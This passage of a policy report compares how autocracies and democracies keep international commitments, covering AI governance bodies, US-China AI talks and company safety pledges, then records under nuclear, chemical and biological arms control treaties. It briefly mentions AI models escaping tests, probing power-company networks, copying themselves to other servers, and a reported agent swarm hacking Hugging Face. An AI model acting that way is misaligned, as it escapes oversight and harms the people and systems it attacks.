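WAICO's founding agreement, which Magliveras goes through article by article, covers only civilian AI. Any state may apply, and the agreement enters into force after just three ratifications. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A member can leave with a year's notice. WAICO is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help members build expertise, and coordinate their rules and technical standards.

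Magliveras describes no duty for members to report on their AI systems or let anyone check them. An article on the law site Völkerrechtsblog had proposed a much stronger organisation, a treaty body that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The council could still become more like this, because it is allowed to create new bodies, and Magliveras thinks it could issue binding principles without a new treaty. But it is also allowed to accept money from companies if the money does not distort its work, so developers could help fund the organisation that coordinates the standards they have to meet.

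| Agreement | Autocracies that joined include | Notable absentees or opponents | Binding? | Checks on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | China, Saudi Arabia, UAE | None among the leading AI powers | No | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Rwanda | China, Brazil, Ireland | No | None |
| Paris, 2025 | China, UAE | United States, Britain | No | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | China | None among the leading AI powers | No | None |
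| Council of Europe convention | None of the four countries compared earlier | China and the Gulf states, not yet eligible | Yes, once in force | Regular reports |
| Network of safety institutes | Singapore | China, UAE, Saudi Arabia | No | None, though members test models together |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members may take part | United States voted against the panel's members | No | None |
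| WAICO | China, Russia, Vietnam, Oman | United States, EU members, India, UAE, Saudi Arabia | Yes, once in force, but with few duties | None known |

Autocracies and democracies have both mostly signed texts that required little of them, so the table does not support the idea that autocracies sign anything while democracies choose carefully. It also does not show that autocracies can be trusted, because the promises are too vague for anyone to see whether a government has broken them.

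### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint text. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published the commitment in its own account of the meeting. Neither government defined control, so it is unclear whether AI may, for instance, filter the warning data a president relies on. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on specific red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*,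 from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Official talks then lapsed until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, sees the same mismatch across the whole summit, with Washington publicizing deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine.

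In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the Chinese scholar Xiao (2026) criticizes Beijing for still not having published its aims for the dialogue by September, which left the United States to propose much of the agenda.

### An alert channel without a threshold

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington that month. China's foreign ministry referred to an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, while the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. Bessent expected it to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not list these topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

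Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what the other side should do after an alert. Suppose a Chinese developer's model escapes from a test and starts probing the computers of American power companies. The developer would have to tell its government, which would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. American officials might discover the intrusion first and take it for an attack if the government waited for certainty, but they might stop paying attention if it reported every minor escape. An agreed threshold for reporting would reduce both problems and make it easier to establish later that a government had broken its promise by staying silent.

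Earlier channels between the United States and China have a poor record. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that in 2023 the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. American officials had the same trouble in 1999, after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Chinese officials may hesitate to answer until their leaders have settled on a position. Such a delay would be a serious handicap in an AI incident, particularly because Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several agencies.

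Sun is more hopeful, arguing that an alert channel does not require strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerability. That seems right for accidents that both governments want to contain, but less so for an incident that would embarrass a leading company or reveal a secret programme. Companies would usually be the first to know of an incident, but as Lim and Kok note, they have no role in the plan yet.

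### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The evidence for this agreement is his account, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and his wording changed within a single interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

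The broadest wording would prohibit a drone from choosing and striking a target by itself, while the narrowest would allow a general to launch an operation and leave every later choice of target to machines. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or just watching a screen.

The understanding is still a small change. Earlier in 2026, at a summit in Spain, the United States and China both declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 governments present signed. Each may find it easier to accept a limit that it negotiated with its main rival. But outsiders could hardly check this one, and without a common text the two governments could disagree about what they had promised.

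Kimmel describes an earlier case of that problem. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable.

Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a binding agreement with real force is probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and shares some methods for testing models. American officials would not have to believe Chinese assurances, but they could tell from detailed conversations whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. That would be useful to know, though a government can understand a risk well and still decide to take it.

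### Access to technology

For many poorer countries, the main attraction of an AI agreement is help with AI. Ethiopia's technology ministry presented WAICO membership as part of its commitment to emerging technologies and digital partnerships, according to *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026). Xi has promised developing countries training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO mostly packages activities China already carried out with individual countries.

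A government's wish to stay on good terms with both American and Chinese suppliers does not depend much on whether it is democratic. Kenya and Indonesia, both democracies, signed the summit statements at Bletchley and Seoul and then joined WAICO, which helps them keep both relationships.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia, both closed autocracies, stayed out of WAICO even though many of its members are also autocracies. They probably did so because they rely on American chips for their planned data centres. In January 2026 the UAE also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. Xiao reports that some in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

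A government that joins an agreement to get technology has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier, but it will restrain its own companies only if the supplier asks it to. So far, WAICO's members have received no such request.

### Influence and status

China's leaders also want a larger part in writing the rules. The network of AI safety institutes formed without China, and Chinese experts are reluctant to join arrangements that others designed. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in AI Safety in China, writes that China would not accept a passive role in compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. In any future agreement on inspections, China would therefore be more likely to accept checks that its officials helped design than identical ones designed by the United States.

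Blablová expects WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the United Nations and to open markets for Chinese AI. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting standards gradually changes what countries regard as normal practice, and he worries that this will spread state control of information. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely plural or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

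Smaller countries may accept that risk. An opinion article in Asia Times points out that many are used to following rules that others wrote, so an invitation to help write some is attractive even if the host shapes the outcome.

Status is harder to separate from influence as a motive for joining. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's signing and told the conference that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported the remark prominently. Elected leaders want publicity too. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Kimmel thinks either government might want to talk about AI without acting, to look responsible, fill out a thin summit statement, or delay binding rules.

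### Fear of accidents and of non-state groups

Some Chinese interest in safety looks sincere, because the dangers would affect China too. Xiao thinks the most promising subject for early cooperation is misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups, starting with cyberattacks and biology. Neither the Chinese nor the American government gains if a criminal group uses either country's models to shut down hospitals.

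AI accidents have also become less hypothetical. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese open-source model reportedly helped contain the incident, and Xiao cites it as evidence that managing such failures requires international cooperation.

Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible subjects for US-China talks by their value and their chance of progress. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on unofficial AI safety dialogues. The former officials thought only two subjects had a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The safety experts were more optimistic about almost everything. When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, the leading subjects included chemical and biological weapons, and non-state actors. The sample is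 tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but it included no Chinese officials who might have reason to exaggerate their government's interest.

Fear is the best motive for compliance, since a frightened government would take precautions even if nobody checked. But it works only against dangers both sides want to avoid. China may want to keep a powerful model away from terrorists and still want its own companies to build that model first. American leaders have similar priorities. When Trump agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

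### Keeping the regime secure

Unlike most elected leaders, autocrats want to protect a system that voters cannot change. China's domestic chatbot rules serve this purpose. Its international proposals stress national sovereignty, meaning that each government decides how to govern AI in its own country. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, took a similar position in a statement on AI. Its members agreed to coordinate rules and standards while respecting sovereignty, and to keep any funding of one another's AI projects voluntary (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*).

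This helps explain which agreements autocracies are comfortable joining. WAICO does not require them to protect critics or journalists, while the Council of Europe's convention would require much more of them. Ludovika found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO beyond references to safe AI.

Regime security also affects what governments mean by the terms in an agreement. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting users, or protecting the state and its own technology from foreign threats. An American negotiator could believe that both sides had promised to prevent loss of control, while the Chinese side had promised to keep models' output politically acceptable. Defining the terms by particular tests, such as whether a model tries to copy itself to another server, would make them harder to misread. An autocracy would also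 find such a definition easier to accept, because the test reveals nothing about how the state treats its opponents.

### Company promises as an early test

Companies have made promises that outsiders can check, while governments have made few. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government called it a world first that companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had signed the same promises. Four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, if they had not already done so, explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. Anyone could check online whether they had published one.

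By March 2025, a month after that summit, 12 of the 20 had published one. European rules on general-purpose models took effect that August and gave companies a legal reason to write such documents, so the March count is a better test of voluntary promises than a later one.

| Home of the company | Signatories | Published by March 2025 | Had not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
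| UAE | 2 | 1 (G42) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection |
| Other democracies | 4 | 2 (Cohere, Naver) | Mistral, Samsung |

One of the five companies from the two autocracies kept the promise to publish, compared with 11 of the 15 from democracies. If a company's home country made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. This is suggestive evidence that home country matters, but American companies account for most of the democracies' good record. In other democracies, only half the signatories published, the same share as in the UAE.

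Some companies also had less to write about. 01.AI had given up training the largest models by early 2025, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. This does not explain Zhipu and MiniMax, which both kept building advanced models. The United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, a month before the deadline, which gave the company less reason to impress foreign governments. A model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reportedly helped in the Hugging Face incident, and Xiao names the company's co-founder Tang Jie among the Chinese AI leaders who now discuss safety evaluation in public.

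G42, by contrast, had reason to publish a safety framework. It needed American chips and had taken a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, so a framework helped reassure the people it depended on. The framework set thresholds for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in the same emirate, signed the same promise but did not publish a framework. Both had the same ruler, so the difference is more likely due to what each stood to gain.

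The companies promised to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. Elon Musk's xAI is counted among the 12 because of a draft, and it then missed its own three-month deadline for a final version. Journalists and campaigners noticed, and xAI published the final version in August 2025. Checking whether G42 follows its framework would be harder than noticing a missed deadline, because an internal board judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and G42's chairman also leads Abu Dhabi's AI council.

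## Their record under arms control treaties

Governments have promised so little about AI that their compliance can't yet be tested. Arms control treaties offer a better test because they set definite limits on weapons that some members badly wanted. The oldest have been in force for half a century, long enough for some secret violations to come to light.

### Counting the nuclear violators

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) provides the largest sample. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their accounts of nuclear material and inspects their facilities. If the agency finds a serious problem, its board of 35 governments decides whether the country has failed to comply.

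Eight cases reached the IAEA's board between 1991 and 2008, according to *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The board found Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria in non-compliance and referred them to the Security Council for action. Romania and Libya had admitted their violations and were correcting them, so the board reported them to the Council for information only. It treated the failures of South Korea and Egypt as a serious concern but did not report them to the Council.

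| Country | First reported | Government when it broke the rules | How the violation came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Saddam Hussein's personalist regime | Information from outside the agency |
| Romania | 1992 | One-party state dominated by Nicolae Ceaușescu | The next government reported it |
| North Korea | 1993 | One-party state dominated by Kim Il Sung | IAEA inspections |
| Iran | 2003 | Clerical autocracy | Information from outside the agency |
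| Libya | 2004 | Muammar Gaddafi's personalist regime | Libya admitted it |
| South Korea | 2004 | Military rule in the early 1980s, democracy in 2000 | South Korea declared it |
| Egypt | 2004 | Autocracy under Hosni Mubarak | IAEA review of Egypt's records |
| Syria | 2008 | Autocracy under the Assad family | Information from outside the agency |

All six countries that the board reported to the Security Council were autocracies when they broke the rules. Calculating a rate requires the number of autocracies and democracies under safeguards. Nord and colleagues list 92 autocracies and 87 democracies today. Excluding the nuclear powers and places without a full safeguards agreement leaves roughly 80 of each.

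On that estimate, about 7.5% of autocracies have had a violation reported to the Security Council, and no democracies have. Adding Egypt and South Korea raises the rates to about 9% for autocracies and 1% for democracies. These rates are rough because they compare violations from several decades with the number of governments today. Autocracies were more common in the 1980s, when some of the violations took place, so their true rate is probably a little lower.

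Nearly all the known violators were autocracies, but more than nine in ten autocracies had no reported violation. The second fact is more useful to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement with a particular autocracy. Vietnam, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are among those with no reported violation. China is a recognised nuclear power, so the same inspections do not apply to it.

The difference between autocracies and democracies is unlikely to be luck. If the type of government made no difference, there would be about a 1.4% chance that all six were autocracies. But autocracy may not be the whole explanation, because five of the eight cases came from the Middle East, where several governments feared attack by their neighbours.

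A low rate of violation is also less reassuring than it looks, because most countries have never tried to build a nuclear bomb and so gave up little by joining the treaty. A limit on frontier AI would matter mainly for the few countries that want to exceed it, and such countries have a worse record of compliance than average.

### What the count leaves out

The board's findings depend on where people looked. Routine safeguards work uncovered only two of the eight cases, North Korea and Egypt. Libya had been trying to enrich uranium for more than a decade before it confessed. Romania conducted secret experiments in 1985. The agency learned of them in 1992 only because a revolution had replaced Ceaușescu's government, and without that revolution Romania might still count as compliant.

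Other programmes never led to a finding. Weeks and the political scientist Christopher Way used two datasets to compile a list of nuclear weapons programmes. It includes programmes in Taiwan, South Korea and Yugoslavia, all autocracies at the time, in years when they had already joined the treaty. The board's later case against South Korea concerned separate experiments.

Politics affects the findings too. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, notes that board members represent governments with different interests and allies. Findlay also says the agency has too long hidden some states' troubling records in general assessments, and urges it to publish its annual report on how each country implements safeguards. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* argues that South Korea and Egypt were effectively cases of non-compliance as well. Both were close to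 the United States, but only Egypt was an autocracy, so the leniency seems to have depended more on alliances than on the type of government.

American intelligence agencies, which supply much of the outside information on compliance, concentrate on rivals. The compliance report from the U.S. Department of State (2025) has NPT sections on only four countries: Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria. All four are autocracies, and none is an American ally.

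Unequal scrutiny could in theory produce the whole pattern. Suppose ten of the 80 autocracies and ten of the 80 democracies cheated, and outsiders caught 60% of the cheating autocracies but only 10% of the cheating democracies. They would find six cheating autocracies and one cheating democracy, which is close to the real record. But it is at least as likely that outsiders missed more cheating in autocracies, because closed states can hide more from journalists and former employees. If outsiders caught only half of the autocracies that cheated, the true number would be 12, or 15% of the group, and most autocracies would still have complied.

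### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

Compliance does not show that a treaty works, since governments often sign treaties that require only what they already meant to do. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, points out that every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has reason to say it never wanted a bomb, so outsiders can't tell which members the treaty restrained.

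Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get around this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, given its other characteristics. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that had about the same estimated chance of membership.

In the matched sample, treaty members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, only six had linked the treaty to less proliferation. The other seven had mixed or insignificant results.

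The matching cannot account for intentions that governments hide. A leader who secretly wants a bomb may stay out of the treaty and avoid any behaviour that would reveal this, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. CSIS notes that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result, and calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate supports the case for verification, since inspections are a central part of the treaty. But it combines the effect of inspections with those of other factors, including access to technology and pressure from allies, and it does not separate democracies from autocracies.

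According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only member to withdraw, announced its exit in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. However, it had separated some of its plutonium while still a member.

### Rule by one person and the bomb

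*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, argues that the type of government affects nuclear proliferation. Most researchers had long thought the two had little to do with each other. The paper argues that earlier studies missed the effect because they grouped all autocracies together when comparing them with democracies. Weeks had already criticised research on military threats for the same reason.

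Their theory is that a personalist ruler has more to gain from nuclear weapons and faces fewer obstacles to building them. The weapons can deter foreign powers from overthrowing the regime. A strong conventional army could also provide some deterrence, but its officers might stage a coup. A personalist ruler also faces no party or military leadership able to refuse to fund the program. One estimate puts North Korea's spending on nuclear weapons at $700 million a year, nearly 2% of its economy.

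Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions for the years up to 1999, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the politburo merely approved the leader's decisions. On that basis, they classify Stalin and Mao as personalist, but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin. The study covers 1946 to 2009 and uses two lists of nuclear programmes, because researchers disagree about when some began and ended.

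| Measure | First list of programmes | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Years spent pursuing a bomb, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years spent pursuing a bomb, all other governments | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit for personalist regimes, relative to others, with controls | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |

The last row controls for military resources, national income and the number of neighbouring countries, and excludes countries too small to try to build a bomb. Way and Weeks left a country's history of conflict out of their main analysis because personalist rulers start more conflicts, and controlling for a consequence of personalism could distort its estimated effect. When they added measures of conflict as a check, the result held.

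Personalist regimes might spend longer trying to build bombs because they are bad at it. Libya, for example, tried from 1970 to 2003 without success. To account for this, Way and Weeks ran another test that counted only the start of each programme. In a basic version of that test, personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely as other governments to start a programme in a given year. This estimate is less certain, because only 15 to 17 programmes began in the period.

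The study measures whether governments sought nuclear weapons, not whether they broke the treaty, and some of the programmes began before the treaty existed. But its finding fits the list of violators, since five of the six were personalist or close to it. Way and Weeks classify Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as personalist, and Romania under Ceaușescu was at least close to the type. They do not classify Iran as personalist.

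Personalist regimes made up 23% of autocracies in 1988 and 40% in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), another US think tank. Even at the higher share, five or more of six randomly chosen autocracies would be personalist only about 4% of the time. This is the best evidence from arms control that autocracies differ in how far others can trust them. It is also a reason for concern about China if Xi Jinping's rule continues to become more personal.

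### One Soviet government, two treaties

The late Soviet Union allows an unusually direct comparison because the same leaders were bound by one treaty with intrusive inspections and another with none.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders joined the treaty and then expanded their weapons programme, hiding part of it within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

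In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

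By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, and some were stationed permanently at the gates of a missile plant in the other country. The Soviet inspectors were at a Hercules factory in Utah, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University.

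The type of government cannot explain why Soviet leaders kept their promise on missiles and broke their promise on germ weapons in the same years. The obvious explanation is that missiles are easier to count, which makes compliance easier to verify. Other possible reasons are that Mikhail Gorbachev needed the missile deal to improve relations with the United States, and that germ weapons offered a secret advantage over the Americans, who had given up their own in 1969.

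The Soviet biological weapons programme is some evidence against the view that collective leaderships bind themselves. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had the same kind of politburo that had removed Khrushchev, but its senior members had no reason to punish anyone for a violation that they approved of and that foreigners could not prove.

Democracies helped to keep the Biological Weapons Convention weak. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, arguing that they would miss cheating while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. Elected governments also face the trade-off between transparency and security.

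### Russia after the inspectors left

INF inspections ended in 2001 because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them. According to the US government, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008. Russia apparently flew the missile a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of test, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a mobile missile that could fly a prohibited distance.

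In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by testing a new missile. Russia denied the accusation and later deployed the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. This sequence suggests that inspections had helped, but ending them may not have caused the violation. Inspectors had visited declared sites, so they could have missed a new missile at a test range. American intelligence did detect the missile, but Russia faced little punishment for years.

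New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the deadline in February 2018. Inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic halted them in 2020. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation but said it would still respect the limits.

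American officials soon lost confidence in their figures, and by early 2025 they could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed below the warhead limit throughout the previous year. This did not prove that Russia had cheated, but an agreement loses much of its value once members cannot tell whether the others are complying.

New START lapsed in February 2026. It had allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not agree on a formal replacement. The lapse left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since the 1970s.

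Russia kept its promises on long-range weapons reasonably well while inspectors could check, and its government was autocratic for most of that time. But it ended the inspections once its relations with the United States collapsed. By then, every penalty that could have been threatened had already been imposed over the war in Ukraine.

### Chemical weapons: declared and undeclared

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 mostly visit sites that governments declare. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre, about 100 international civil servants enforce the convention. Members can also demand a surprise visit, known as a challenge inspection, to any site in another country, but none ever has.

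Inspectors confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total. Russia declared the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States finished in 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked much less well for undeclared weapons than for declared ones. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams had removed the last of them by mid-2014. But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks, including a 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that year, and members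 of the convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

Russia's case is similar. Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia. In 2020 another Novichok agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. Inspectors counting tonnes of declared agent would be unlikely to notice the small amounts needed for an assassination.

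China's record is cleaner, as far as outsiders can tell. It declared former production plants but no stockpile, and inspectors verified that it had destroyed or converted the plants. The US government has said it cannot certify that China declared all its past work, and it worries about Chinese research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. But the US has not shown that China keeps chemical weapons. Such suspicions should not be counted as violations or as proof of compliance.

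These cases support the sceptics more than the missile treaties do. Syria and Russia gave up large stocks under observation, which shows autocracies can carry out expensive promises. But both appear to have kept or made smaller quantities where inspectors were not looking. Partial compliance can make cheating easier, because a government that has publicly destroyed thousands of tonnes looks trustworthy.

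### Iran with and without inspectors

In 2005, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement after years of undeclared nuclear work. Under a 2015 deal with six major powers and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

Iran, an autocracy under strong inspection, largely kept to the nuclear deal while it lasted. The United States left first, withdrawing in May 2018 and reimposing sanctions. From May 2019, Iran openly dropped the limits one by one, while inspectors continued to check its declared material. By January 2020 it said that none of the deal's limits applied any longer, as UNIDIR recounts.

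On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more of them.

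IAEA inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025. At a board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). In the quarter before the meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

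Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). This fear is plausible, since an inspection report could help an attacker choose targets, but Iran could also be using it as an excuse to hide material. Outsiders have had no access for a year and a half, so they can't tell which is true.

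### The same test for democracies

The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after the final deadline of April 2012. Russia was five years late. Democracy was part of the reason for the American delay, because residents near several depots opposed incinerators and Congress made the army develop other methods for two of the depots. The delay was still a much smaller breach than hiding weapons, since it was public and international inspectors monitored the stocks throughout.

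South Korea's nuclear experiments are the closest democratic parallel to the secret violations. In 2000, government scientists enriched uranium with lasers without telling the IAEA. They made only milligrams, far less than the kilograms needed for a weapon. South Korea disclosed the work in August 2004, six months after a protocol giving inspectors wider access took effect. Inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued, and every year since 2007 the agency has concluded that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

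This shows that a democracy can break safeguards rules for years without its press or voters noticing. None of the eight countries had the stronger protocol in force when it broke the rules. The protocol later led South Korea to admit its violations, so better verification helped to correct a democracy too.

Democracies more often leave a treaty openly. The United States left the Iran deal, the INF Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, in 2020, the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack.

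India and Israel, both democracies, built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, while Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea joined it and then worked on secret nuclear programmes. This fits the idea that elected leaders choose their commitments more carefully. It also makes democracies' record under the treaty look better than it otherwise would, because the democracies most tempted to build weapons never joined.

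### How strong the checks were

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), from a project at Uppsala University, compares the treaties more systematically, scoring verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score gives most weight to the number of checks and how intrusive inspections can be. It also reflects whether inspections happen automatically, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and whether the agreement provides for monitoring by satellites and similar means.

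| Agreement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I, 1991 | 58.69 | The United States and Russia made the required cuts by 2001 |
| New START, 2010 | 56.84 | Both met the limits; Russia later stopped inspections |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 53.74 | Both destroyed their missiles; Russia built a banned one after inspections ended |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 48.82 | Iran largely complied until the United States left |
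| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 18.82 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

The four highest-scoring agreements each had at least one autocratic party, so autocracies have accepted some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated. They did so when they got something comparable in return, such as equal access to American sites or relief from sanctions.

A weapon's danger predicted less well how thoroughly states checked it. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the others, and biological weapons were a large exception. Wan and colleagues put more weight on political conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict inspections from the other, while treaties with many members tended to have weaker inspections.

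The good results at the top of the table may not come from inspections alone, because governments that already want an agreement to succeed may both accept strong inspections and comply. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose. They describe what a treaty provides for, so New START kept its high score for three years after Russia had suspended it.

### Which view each pattern favours

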